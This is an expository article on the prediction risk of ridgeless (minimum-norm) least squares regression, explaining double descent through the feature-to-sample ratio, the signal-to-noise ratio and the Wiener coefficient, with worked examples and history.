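# Ridgeless least squares: how its risk depends on the feature-to-sample ratio and the signal-to-noise ratio

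## What are ridgeless least squares, signal-to-noise ratio and the Wiener coefficient?

Linear regression predicts a number, the response, as a weighted sum of other numbers, the features. The weights are usually set by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors on the available data. With more samples than features, there is normally one best set of weights. With more features than samples, there are normally infinitely many sets that fit the data exactly, so a further rule must choose among them. Ridgeless least squares chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights or, equivalently, the smallest Euclidean norm.

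Statisticians long regarded an exact fit to noisy data as a mistake. They became more interested in exact fits in the late 2010s because large neural networks often predict well even though they fit their training data exactly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues worked out how well the minimum-norm rule predicts when there are many features and many samples in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). The error peaks when the number of features equals the number of samples, and can fall again as more features are added. In the simplest setting, the error depends on the ratio of features to samples and on the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

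### The data model

Sample i, for i from 1 to n, consists of a response yᵢ and a vector xᵢ of p features. The model is

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ,

where β is an unknown vector of p coefficients and εᵢ is noise, independent of the features, with mean zero and variance σ². The features have mean zero. In the basic version they are also isotropic: uncorrelated with one another, each with variance 1. Stacking the samples as rows of an n × p matrix X turns the model into y = Xβ + ε.

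When the features are isotropic, the part of the response they determine, xᵀβ, has variance β₁² + … + βₚ² = ‖β‖². This variance is the signal strength, r², and the signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = r²/σ². How the signal is spread over the coefficients doesn't affect r². For example, four hundred coefficients of 0.1 give r² = 4, and so does a single coefficient of 2 among 399 zeros. Hastie and colleagues show that, for isotropic features, the limiting error depends on β only through r².

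In a small example with one sample and two features, let the true coefficients be β = (2, 1) and the noise variance be 1, so r² = 5 and the SNR is 5. If the features are x = (1, 2) and the noise is +1, the signal is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 and the observed response is 5.

### The minimum-norm solution

Least squares minimises ‖y − Xb‖² over all weight vectors b. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXb = Xᵀy. If p ≤ n and no feature is a linear combination of the others, XᵀX has an inverse, and the only solution is ordinary least squares, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If p > n, XᵀX has no inverse, and the null space of X, the set of vectors v with Xv = 0, has dimension at least p − n. Adding any such v to a solution leaves the fitted values unchanged.

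In the small case, the condition is b₁ + 2b₂ = 5. The vectors (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all satisfy it, with squared norms 25, 10 and 5. The solution (1, 2) has the smallest possible norm and is a multiple of x. Every other solution equals (1, 2) plus some multiple of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to x.

Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica, in a 2023 lecture note in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, prove the general statement with little more than Pythagoras. Every least-squares solution has the form X⁺y + v, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse (an inverse that exists for any matrix) and v lies in the null space. The two pieces are at right angles, so their squared norms add, and the total is smallest when v = 0. The minimum-norm estimator is therefore

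β̂ = X⁺y.

The singular value decomposition gives a formula for X⁺, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer use in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) to treat all shapes of X at once. The decomposition expresses X as a sum of terms sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the singular values sᵢ are positive, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vᵢ. Then β̂ is the sum of (uᵢᵀy / sᵢ)vᵢ. Each term takes the component of y along uᵢ, divides it by sᵢ, and places the result along vᵢ. Dividing by a small singular value magnifies any noise in y along uᵢ.

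Interpolation follows in one line. When p ≥ n and the rows of X are linearly independent, X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, so

Xβ̂ = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y.

The fit passes through every training response, noise included. In the small case the fitted value is 5, although the signal was only 4.

Mattsson and colleagues give a modest reason to prefer the smallest norm. The component of β in the null space has no effect on the training data, so the data carry no information about it, and setting it to zero is the natural default. Bandeira and colleagues add an analogy from physics, where systems settle into the lowest-energy state their constraints allow. The analogy is appealing but proves little about prediction, because the true β may well have a large null-space component, which the estimator misses entirely.

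The name "ridgeless" comes from ridge regression, which minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² for some penalty λ > 0. The penalty makes the solution unique whatever the shape of X. In the small case, the solution is (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), which is about (0.83, 1.67) at λ = 1 and (0.998, 1.996) at λ = 0.01. For any X and y, the ridge solution approaches β̂ as λ shrinks to zero.

### Gradient descent started at zero

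Nobody has to ask for the smallest norm. Gradient descent, which improves the weights by repeated small steps against the slope of the error, arrives there by itself if it starts at zero. For the least-squares loss each step is

b⁽ᵏ⁾ = b⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + tXᵀ(y − Xb⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾), with b⁽⁰⁾ = 0,

and Hastie and colleagues take the step size t positive and no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. That bound guarantees convergence to some least-squares solution. Now look at what each step adds: Xᵀ times a vector, which is a combination of the rows of X. Starting from zero, the weights can never leave the row space, the set of all such combinations, and neither can their limit. Only one least-squares solution lies in the row space. If there were two, their difference would lie in the row space and in the null space at once, and since these are at right angles the difference would have to be zero.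 The one solution is β̂.

With x = (1, 2), y = 5 and step size t = 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (1, 2). The solution depends on the starting point. Weights that start at (5, 0) never move, because they already fit the data and the gradient there is zero.

The result matters for neural networks because it shows that a training procedure with no penalty term still selects one particular interpolating solution. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the same result for regression on fixed nonlinear features, provided the initialisation is suitable. Hastie and colleagues called the corresponding question "broadly open" for networks whose features change during training.

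### Risk, test error, bias and variance

To judge an estimator, draw a new feature vector x₀ from the same distribution as the training features. Hastie and colleagues define the risk as

R_X(β̂; β) = E[(x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)² | X],

the expected squared gap between the prediction and the true regression function. The average runs over the test point and the training noise, while the training features X stay as they are. For isotropic features the risk reduces to E[‖β̂ − β‖² | X], the expected squared distance between estimated and true coefficients.

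Test error instead compares the prediction with the new response y₀, which includes noise, so test error equals the risk plus σ². Because σ² is the same for every estimator, it doesn't change their ranking. But when σ² is much larger than the risks, a tenfold gap in risk may barely show in test error.

The null risk is the risk of always predicting zero. In the isotropic model it equals r², and any method worth using should have a lower risk. In the small case, the null risk is 5 and the corresponding test error is 6.

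Risk splits into two parts. Bias, in the squared form used throughout this subject, is the squared distance between the average estimate and the truth. Variance is the expected squared scatter of the estimate around its own average. Write Π for the projection onto the null space of X. For the minimum-norm estimator with isotropic features,

bias = ‖Πβ‖², variance = σ²(1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …).

The bias comes from the part of the signal in the null space of X, which the training data do not constrain. The variance comes from noise, which is magnified when the estimator divides by the singular values of X. When p ≤ n and X has full rank, the null space contains only the zero vector, so the bias is zero and the whole risk is variance.

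In the small case, with x = (1, 2) fixed, the estimate averages (0.8, 1.6) over many draws of the noise. The squared distance from this average to the true coefficients (2, 1) is 1.8. The only singular value has square 5, so the variance is 0.2. The risk is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, well under the null risk of 5.

The risk is conditional on X, and with so little data it depends heavily on which X is drawn. If the features had been (0.1, 0.2), the bias would still be 1.8, because it depends only on the direction of x, but the variance would be 20. This dependence on the particular draw disappears in large samples, provided that the numbers of features and samples grow in proportion.

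The aspect ratio γ = p/n is the number of features divided by the number of samples. Fifty features and 200 samples give γ = 0.25, and 400 features with the same 200 samples give γ = 2. The interpolation threshold is γ = 1, beyond which the model can fit the training data exactly. In the proportional limit, n and p both grow without bound while p/n tends to a fixed γ, for example from 200 samples and 400 features to 2,000 and 4,000. Signal strength r² stays constant, so individual coefficients must shrink. If all are equal and r² = 4, each is 0.1 at p = 400 and about 0.03 at p = 4,000. In this limit the conditional risk converges, for almost every draw of the features, to a value that depends only on γ, r² and σ².

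Older large-sample theory keeps p fixed while n grows, so γ and the risk of least squares both go to zero. It is easy to carry that intuition over to the proportional limit by mistake. An exercise in *Mathematics of Data Science* treats XᵀX (with suitably scaled entries) as converging to the identity matrix when n and p grow together. Each entry converges, but the eigenvalues stay spread out, and the variance depends on the eigenvalues. At γ = 0.5, replacing XᵀX with the identity understates the error of least squares by a factor of two.

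### The U-shaped curve

The textbook account of model size rests on the same split. A more flexible model can get closer to the truth, so its bias is lower, but it also follows the noise more closely, so its variance is higher. As flexibility increases, the sum falls and then rises in a U shape, and the best model is at the bottom. An exercise by Bandeira and colleagues uses five points from a parabola with a little noise. A straight line misses the curvature however much data there is. A fourth-degree polynomial goes through all five points but is liable to swing between them. The quadratic is about right. On this account, a model with zero training error is far up the right side of the U, and more parameters can only make it worse.

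Double descent is the observation that test error sometimes rises as a model grows towards the interpolation threshold, as the classical U-shaped curve predicts, then falls again as the model keeps growing. Mikhail Belkin and co-authors named the pattern after finding it in neural networks and random forests. The bias-variance decomposition still holds, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, also points out. However, variance does not always keep growing with the number of parameters. For the minimum-norm estimator, it falls once the feature-to-sample ratio γ passes 1.

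The basic isotropic model doesn't produce the initial descent of the U-shaped risk curve. It includes every relevant feature, so it has no bias below the threshold, and its risk rises from near zero to the peak. The descent appears only when the model leaves out part of the signal.

### The Wiener coefficient

Set regression aside for a moment and consider a single noisy measurement, m = s + e. The signal s has mean zero and variance r², the noise e has mean zero and variance σ², and the two are uncorrelated. What multiple of m is the best guess of s? For a guess am, the expected squared error is

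E[(s − am)²] = (1 − a)²r² + a²σ².

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking and the second is the noise let through. The derivative with respect to a vanishes when (1 − a)r² = aσ², which gives

a = r²/(r² + σ²) = SNR/(1 + SNR).

This factor is the Wiener coefficient, ω. With it, the error is ωσ², the smallest of any linear guess. The derivation uses only means, variances and the absence of correlation, so this result holds for any distribution. No nonlinear rule does better if the signal and the noise are both Gaussian, but if s is always +1 or −1 and the noise is Gaussian, the nonlinear rule tanh(m/σ²) has a smaller error than every linear rule.

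In the regression model y = xᵀβ + ε, the Wiener coefficient ω = r²/(r² + σ²) is also the signal's share of the response's variance, since y has variance r² + σ² and r² of it comes from the signal. It is therefore the highest R² (the fraction of the response's variance that a prediction explains) that anyone could reach on new data, even knowing β exactly. The signal-to-noise ratio can be recovered from ω as SNR = ω/(1 − ω).

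The table compares three ways of guessing s from m. It sets the noise variance to 1, so the signal variance equals the SNR.

| SNR | ω | Error if the guess is m | Error if the guess is 0 | Error if the guess is ωm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

At an SNR of 9, taking the measurement at face value gives only slightly more expected squared error than ideal shrinkage. At an SNR of 0.01, it gives a hundred times as much error as ignoring the measurement, and even ideal shrinkage gives only one per cent less error than ignoring it.

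The Wiener coefficient is named after Norbert Wiener, whose work on signal processing in the 1940s showed how best to recover a signal from a noisy recording. Bandeira and colleagues call it the "Wiener gain" and show that ridge regression applies a factor of this kind separately along each singular direction of X. They do not connect it to double descent, which their chapter on deep learning covers in one paragraph, without a formula or any mention of the SNR.

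In their isotropic results, Hastie and colleagues write the Wiener coefficient ω simply as SNR/(SNR + 1). Below the interpolation threshold, in the proportional limit, least squares beats the null risk only while the feature-to-sample ratio γ is less than ω. At an SNR of 4 with 1,000 samples, predicting zero becomes the better choice once there are about 800 features.

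## What does the risk converge to, and why?

In the proportional limit, with isotropic features, the risk of ridgeless least squares converges to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

Below the interpolation threshold, the risk is all variance and does not depend on the signal strength r². Above it, the bias is r²(1 − 1/γ) and the variance is σ²/(γ − 1). The variance goes to infinity as γ approaches 1 from either side.

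Hastie and colleagues prove the result for γ > 1 under three conditions. First, the p features of a sample are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Second, their distributions have thin enough tails, which holds if all features share one distribution with a finite moment of order slightly above four. Third, ‖β‖² equals r² for every p. The result for γ < 1 is older, and they take it from random matrix theory. It also holds for correlated features, as long as the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix stays above a fixed positive constant.

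The table evaluates the limit for r² = 4 and σ² = 1, where the null risk is 4.

| γ | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

The SNR determines whether the risk drops below the null risk beyond the threshold, as it does here. Each row is a different regression problem, not the same regression with more features added. Because r² stays at 4, going from γ = 2 to γ = 4 with the same number of samples spreads the same signal over twice as many coefficients.

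### The bias: how much of β the samples can see

With isotropic features, the bias is the squared length of the part of β in the null space of X. The rest of β lies in the row space, which is a random n-dimensional subspace when p > n. The bias therefore depends on how much of β, a fixed vector in p dimensions, lies in that subspace.

Suppose the features are Gaussian. Independent standard Gaussian coordinates have no preferred direction, so rotating all the samples together leaves the distribution of X unchanged. Every orientation of the row space is equally likely, and the expected squared length it captures from β can't depend on where β points. We can therefore pretend that β points along the first coordinate axis, or the second, or any other. Write P for the projection onto the row space. If β points along axis j, the captured squared length is r²Pⱼⱼ. These p quantities all have the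 same expectation, and they add up to r² times the trace of P. The trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto, here n. Each expectation is therefore r²n/p, and

E[bias] = r²(1 − n/p),

which tends to r²(1 − 1/γ).

In the earlier example with one sample and two features, where r² = 5, the expected bias is 2.5. The sample (1, 2) gave a bias of 1.8 because it points closer to β than most directions do.

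In large problems, the share of a fixed vector's squared length captured by a random subspace varies little from draw to draw. *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) uses the fact that projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random vector of the same length onto a fixed subspace. If the fixed subspace is the first n of p coordinates, the captured share has the same distribution as the share of the random vector's squared length in those coordinates. With n = 200 and p = 400, this share averages one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

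Non-Gaussian features can have preferred directions. If every feature is +1 or −1, for instance, the samples all sit at the corners of a cube. The rotation argument then fails, so Hastie and colleagues use the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n instead. For a small z > 0, they replace the projection onto the null space with a matrix that multiplies each eigenvector by z/(s + z), where s is its eigenvalue. As z shrinks, this factor goes to 1 if s = 0 and to 0 otherwise, so the matrix approaches the projection. A theorem by Francisco Rubio and Xavier Mestre (2011) implies that, in large samples, the bias for a fixed β is the same as if β were spread evenly over all the eigenvectors. The bias is then r² times the fraction of eigenvalues equal to zero. Of the p eigenvalues, p − n are zero, so the bias is again r²(1 − 1/γ).

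### The variance: how far each sample lies from the others

For p > n, the variance is σ² times the trace of the inverse of XXᵀ. This n × n matrix, the Gram matrix, holds the inner products between samples. Its inverse has a geometric meaning. Let Dᵢ be the distance from the feature vector of sample i to the span of the other n − 1 feature vectors. The i-th diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/Dᵢ², so

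variance = σ²(1/D₁² + … + 1/Dₙ²).

These distances matter because an interpolating fit must reproduce the noise εᵢ in response i without changing the fit at any other sample. The weights can therefore move only at right angles to all the other feature vectors. The component of sample i's feature vector in that direction has length Dᵢ, so changing the prediction by εᵢ takes a step of length |εᵢ|/Dᵢ. If the feature vector is almost a linear combination of the others, Dᵢ is tiny, and a modest error in one response changes the weights by a large amount.

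With Gaussian features the distribution of Dᵢ is known exactly. The other samples span n − 1 dimensions, which leaves p − n + 1 dimensions at right angles to them. Dᵢ² is the sum of the squares of p − n + 1 independent standard Gaussian variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with k = p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The density of that distribution is proportional to x^(k/2 − 1)·e^(−x/2). Dividing by x lowers the power by one, and the resulting integral gives

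E[1/Dᵢ²] = 1/(k − 2) for k > 2.

For k = 1 or 2, the expectation is infinite because there is too much probability near zero. Adding up the n terms gives an expected variance of σ²n/(p − n − 1), the trace of the mean of an inverse Wishart matrix. Dividing top and bottom by n and letting n grow gives σ²/(γ − 1).

Below the threshold, the same argument works with features in place of samples. Each feature is a column of X, a vector in n dimensions, and its distance to the span of the other columns measures how much of it they cannot reproduce. The squared distance has n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. The expected variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1), which tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ).

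### Exact formulas for Gaussian data

Leo Breiman and David Freedman worked out the case p ≤ n in 1983. Belkin and colleagues completed the formula for any number of features. They count the noise in a new response as part of the risk, so their expression is larger by σ². After subtracting it, the expected risk with Gaussian features and noise is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,

infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1,

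r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

With 200 samples, 400 features, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the expected risk is 2 + 200/199 ≈ 3.005, close to the limit of 3.

| p | γ | Exact expected risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.010 | 1 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 9.47 | 9 |
| 198 | 0.99 | 198 | 99 |
| 200 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 202 | 1.01 | 200.04 | 100.04 |
| 220 | 1.1 | 10.89 | 10.36 |
| 400 | 2 | 3.005 | 3 |

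The limit is very accurate at γ = 2 but can be off by a factor of two at γ = 1.01. Its accuracy depends on the gap between p and n, because the exact variance has |p − n| − 1 in the denominator where the limit has |p − n|. With only 20 samples and 40 features, the expected risk is 3.05, which is already close to the limit.

These are averages over many draws of the features. For a single draw with n = 200 and p = 400, the standard deviation is about 0.14 for the bias and about 0.01 for the variance term. Most of the variation between draws comes from how β is oriented relative to the samples, and very little comes from how strongly the fit amplifies noise.

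The risk on a given sample can be finite even when the expected risk is infinite. In the example with one sample and two features, p = n + 1, so the expected risk is infinite, but the risk at x = (1, 2) was 2.0. The expectation diverges because samples near the origin cause very large variance and are just common enough to make the average infinite.

### The peak and the smallest eigenvalues

The chi-squared calculation needs Gaussian features. A derivation through eigenvalues does not, and it makes the cause of the peak easier to see. Start with γ < 1 and let s₁, …, sₚ be the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. The variance is

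(σ²/n)(1/s₁ + … + 1/sₚ),

which is σ²p/n times the average of 1/s.

In the proportional limit the eigenvalues stay spread out around 1, and their distribution converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found in 1967. It has the density

√((b − s)(s − a)) / (2πγs) between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

At γ = 0.5 the eigenvalues range from 0.086 to 2.91 and average 1. Their reciprocals average 2, because small eigenvalues raise that average more than large ones lower it.

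The average of 1/s follows from a quadratic equation. For z > 0, let m be the average of 1/(s + z) under the Marchenko–Pastur law. It satisfies

γzm² + (1 − γ + z)m = 1.

At z = 0 this becomes (1 − γ)m = 1, so the average of 1/s is 1/(1 − γ) and the variance tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ). The equation also gives the bias for γ > 1. Multiplying it by z, setting q = zm and letting z go to zero leaves γq² = (γ − 1)q, whose relevant solution is q = 1 − 1/γ, the fraction of zero eigenvalues. The variance for γ > 1 follows because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Swapping rows and columns replaces γ with 1/γ, so the variance tends to σ²(1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ) = σ²/(γ − 1).

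The Marchenko–Pastur law is not enough to control the sum of 1/s. It describes the overall distribution of the eigenvalues, which a single stray eigenvalue among thousands would barely change, but one eigenvalue close enough to zero could dominate the sum. Hastie and colleagues rule this out with a theorem of Zhidong Bai and Yong-Quan Yin (1993), which implies that the smallest eigenvalue stays near the lower edge a.

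The risk peaks at γ = 1 because the lower edge of the eigenvalue density, (1 − √γ)², falls to zero there. The edge is 0.086 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0026 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 the density grows like 1/√s near zero, so the average of 1/s is infinite. In a data set with p = n = 200, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is typically below 1/200, which alone adds a few hundred times σ² to the variance. Beyond γ = 1, a gap opens again between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

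In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) track the error during gradient descent. Starting from zero weights, after training time t the noise has added an expected squared error of (σ²/s)(1 − e^(−st))² along a direction with eigenvalue s, in suitable units of time and scale. Noise eventually adds the most error along directions with small nonzero eigenvalues, but this takes a time of about 1/s. Gradient descent never moves along the null-space directions, where the eigenvalue is exactly zero, so these directions add to the bias but pick up no noise. Advani and colleagues call them the frozen subspace.

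When there are many more parameters than samples, training leaves many directions in parameter space unchanged. With far fewer parameters than samples, the data determine the directions well. When the two numbers are nearly equal, the data only barely determine many directions. The formula for the noise error also implies that the peak grows with longer training. Without noise (σ² = 0) there is no peak, and the limiting risk is zero up to γ = 1 and then climbs towards r².

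### Why the risk falls again

Past the threshold, adding features moves each sample farther from the span of the others. The squared distance Dᵢ² averages p − n + 1, so with 200 samples it averages 21 at p = 220 and 201 at p = 400. Fitting the same noise then takes much smaller changes to the weights, so the variance falls. The bias rises, but slowly. The slope of the limiting risk is r²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)², where the first term comes from the bias and the second from the variance. Just above γ = 1 the variance term dominates, so the risk falls whatever the signal strength.

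The norm of the solution follows the same pattern. Hastie and colleagues give the limit of the expected value of ‖β̂‖²:

r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The squared norm of the ridgeless estimate converges to the captured part of the signal plus the variance of the estimate. If the true coefficients have squared norm r² = 4 and the noise variance is σ² = 1, the limit is 5 at a feature-to-sample ratio of γ = 0.5, 13 at γ = 0.9, 13.6 at γ = 1.1, 3 at γ = 2 and 0.51 at γ = 10.

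One would expect the norm to fall as X gains columns. If some weights already fit the responses exactly, the same weights with zeros appended still fit after columns are added, so the smallest norm can't go up, and the extra columns usually let it go down. Hastie and colleagues describe the estimator as becoming, in a sense, more regularised as p grows.

In this model, a smaller norm is only sometimes better. Near the threshold, the norm falls mostly because the estimate contains less noise. Far beyond it, the norm also falls because the estimate loses signal. At γ = 10, the estimate retains a tenth of the squared length of β, and the risk of 3.71 is close to the null risk of 4. As γ grows without bound, the estimate and its predictions shrink to zero.

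### How far the result extends

The limit doesn't require Gaussian features, but uncorrelated features aren't enough. Suppose we multiply all the Gaussian features in sample i by a random factor cᵢ, whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The features still have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The scaling doesn't change the row space, so the bias above the threshold stays the same. But each distance Dᵢ becomes cᵢDᵢ, and 1/cᵢ² averages 4/3, so the variance is a third higher than the formula predicts. The formula fails because the features within a sample are no longer independent. A large value of one makes large values of the others more likely.

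For finite n and p, Hastie and colleagues also bound the distance between the risk and its predicted value. Their bound is an unspecified constant times n^(−1/7), which is 0.47 at n = 200. They expect the actual distance to shrink like n^(−1/2), which agrees with the Gaussian calculation above.

The formula also assumes that the errors in different samples are independent with equal variance, which is rarely true of economic data. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, allow the errors to have any covariance matrix Ω, as long as they are independent of the features, and find that the expected variance depends on Ω only through its trace. For isotropic features, the formula still holds with σ² replaced by the average of the error variances. For example, if each error is half the previous one plus an independent shock of variance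 0.75, each error has variance 1, and the expected risk is the same as with independent errors of variance 1.

The proof requires X to be left-spherical, meaning its distribution does not change when an n × n rotation mixes the samples. Gaussian features with independent samples satisfy this. Since all rotations are equally likely, the directions in which the fit magnifies noise do not tend to line up with the directions in which the noise is large. On average the noise spreads evenly across directions, so only its total amount matters.

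Lee and Lee present the result as an extension to time series, panel data and grouped data. This claim holds for the errors but much less for the features, because left-spherical symmetry requires features from different samples to be uncorrelated, while the predictors in an economic time series are usually correlated from one period to the next.

Lee and Lee also applied ridgeless least squares to data their theorem doesn't cover. They predicted average log wages for groups of white male graduates in California, defined by age, type of degree and field of degree. The training set had 1,415 groups, and the models had between 209 and 2,182 regressors. The regressors are zeros and ones, so X is far from left-spherical. Lee and Lee added artificial noise to the training responses and varied how much of it was common to everyone in the same field. The test error curves were almost identical,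 especially for p > n. This supports their conjecture that the result holds approximately more widely, though they drew the noise only once.

### Rare but very large risks

All these formulas describe an average or a limit. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, ask how often the risk comes out far above either. They set the noise variance to 1 and average over random coefficients, so the bias is a constant b. For fixed n and p, they show that the probability of a risk above b + x falls like a power of x:

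P(risk > b + x) ≈ x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2), up to a constant factor.

The variance is large when one sample lies close to the span of the others or, if p < n, when one feature lies close to the span of the other features. The chance that this distance, Dᵢ, is smaller than some small d is proportional to d^(|p − n| + 1), because the vector must be nearly zero in each of the |p − n| + 1 dimensions outside that span. A distance of d contributes 1/d² to the variance, so the chance that the variance exceeds a large t is proportional to t^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2).

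For example, with one sample, two Gaussian features and σ² = 1, the variance exceeds 20 whenever x₁² + x₂² is below 0.05, which happens about once in 40 draws. It exceeds 200 about once in 400 draws.

The power law agrees with the exact formulas. A quantity with this kind of tail has a finite mean only if the exponent is above 1, which here means |p − n| ≥ 2. Belkin and colleagues find a finite expected risk under the same condition. The variance of the risk is finite only if the exponent is above 2, which means |p − n| ≥ 4.

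Zhu and Lu then let n and p grow together. The probability that the ridgeless risk exceeds its limit by a fixed amount shrinks like e^(−cn log n), with c = |1 − γ|/2. For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, this probability shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Cn²) for some constant C. The penalty limits how much any one small eigenvalue can add to the risk, so a large ridge risk requires many eigenvalues to shift together.

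The term "fragile" fits small samples and cases where n and p are nearly equal, but it is too strong elsewhere. With n = 200 and γ = 2, c·n·log n is about 530, and an event with probability near e^(−530) will never happen in practice, however much more likely it is than the corresponding event for ridge regression.

Choosing a different interpolator would not remove the heavy tail. For p > n, Zhu and Lu extend the lower bound to every linear method that fits the data exactly. This is because each such method must also fit the noise, and the minimum-norm solution does so with the smallest change to the weights. Their proofs require features with a continuous distribution, so they don't cover zero-one indicators like those in the wage data.

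### Early history

The peak was known before the term "double descent" existed. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 physics paper by F. Vallet and co-authors, who trained classifiers on artificial data with the pseudoinverse and plotted their error against the number of samples. A year later, Manfred Opper and co-authors proved, for particular settings with infinitely many features, that the pseudoinverse solution improves as soon as the ratio of samples to features moves away from 1. Physicists often plotted error against that ratio, which is 1/γ.

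Pattern-recognition researchers found the same peak in their own problems. Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin reported in 1998 that adding purely random features could improve a classifier whose error was at the peak. In 2000 Duin published curves on real data that look much like the later double descent plots. The support vector machine, which does not minimise squared error, showed no such peak in these experiments.

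In 2017 Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe circulated the first version of their analysis of gradient descent, which linked the peak to the Marchenko–Pastur law and to the behaviour of large neural networks. Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal named double descent in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They believed that earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern, which prompted Loog and colleagues to write to the journal. The exact Gaussian formulas and the limit theorem of Hastie and colleagues appeared as preprints in March 2019.

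## How does the signal-to-noise ratio shape the curve?

Doubling both the signal strength r² and the noise variance σ² doubles the limiting risk at every feature-to-sample ratio γ. The shape of the curve therefore depends only on the SNR. To compare curves with different SNRs, it helps to divide the risk by the variance of the response, r² + σ². The signal's share of that variance is the Wiener coefficient ω and the noise's share is 1 − ω, so the limit becomes

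(1 − ω)γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

ω(1 − 1/γ) + (1 − ω)/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

On this scale the null risk is ω, and the test error of always predicting zero is 1.

Without the rescaling, a stronger signal can seem to make the fit worse. Hastie and colleagues plot the limiting risk for values of r² from 1 to 5, with σ² fixed at 1. Beyond the interpolation threshold, each extra unit of r² adds 1 − 1/γ to the risk, so the curves for stronger signals are higher. Rescaling only partly removes this effect. The rescaled curves all cross at γ ≈ 2.62, where the risk is about 0.62, and to the right of that point the curves for stronger signals are again higher. This is because a fit with very many features per sample does little better than predicting zero, and predicting zero gives a larger error when the signal is stronger.

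R², the fraction of the response's variance that a prediction explains on new data, avoids the problem. It equals ω minus the rescaled risk, which simplifies to

R² = (ω − γ)/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

R² = ((2ω − 1)γ − ω)/(γ(γ − 1)) when γ > 1.

At any given γ, a larger ω gives a larger R². Predicting zero gives an R² of 0, so a fit with a negative R² is worse than predicting zero.

### Break-even points

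The fit's gain over predicting zero is the signal it captures minus the error it adds by fitting noise. Below the threshold, the fit captures the whole signal, r², and fitting noise adds an error of σ²γ/(1 − γ). The fit therefore beats predicting zero only if γ < ω. As γ rises from 0 to ω, R² falls from ω to 0.

Above the threshold the fit captures only r²/γ and lets in σ²/(γ − 1). To beat predicting zero it needs

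r²/γ > σ²/(γ − 1).

Since 1/(γ − 1) is always larger than 1/γ, this is impossible unless r² > σ², which means an SNR above 1 or, equivalently, ω > 1/2. If the signal is that strong, rearranging gives

γ > SNR/(SNR − 1) = ω/(2ω − 1).

At an SNR of 4, predicting zero has lower risk than ridgeless least squares for every γ between 0.8 and 1.33. At an SNR of 100, this is true only for γ between 0.99 and 1.01.

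These break-even points are limits, but the exact risk for Gaussian data, which Belkin and colleagues finished deriving, gives nearly the same ones. On average, least squares beats predicting zero if p < ω(n − 1), and the interpolating fit does if p > (n + 1)·SNR/(SNR − 1). At an SNR of 4, that means at most 159 features or more than 268 with 200 samples, and at most 15 or more than 28 with 20 samples.

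### Why the boundary is an SNR of 1

Each nonzero singular value sᵢ of X comes with a direction in which the data measure β. The minimum-norm fit estimates the coefficient of β along that direction with an error variance of σ²/sᵢ². In the isotropic model the direction of β doesn't matter, so its squared coefficient along any one direction can be taken to average r²/p. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the signal-to-noise ratio of that single measurement:

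SNRᵢ = (sᵢ²/p)·SNR.

Bandeira and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio in each direction to compute its Wiener coefficient, the factor by which to shrink the measurement. The ridgeless fit doesn't shrink at all, and using a measurement unshrunk gives a lower expected squared error than ignoring it only if its signal-to-noise ratio is above 1.

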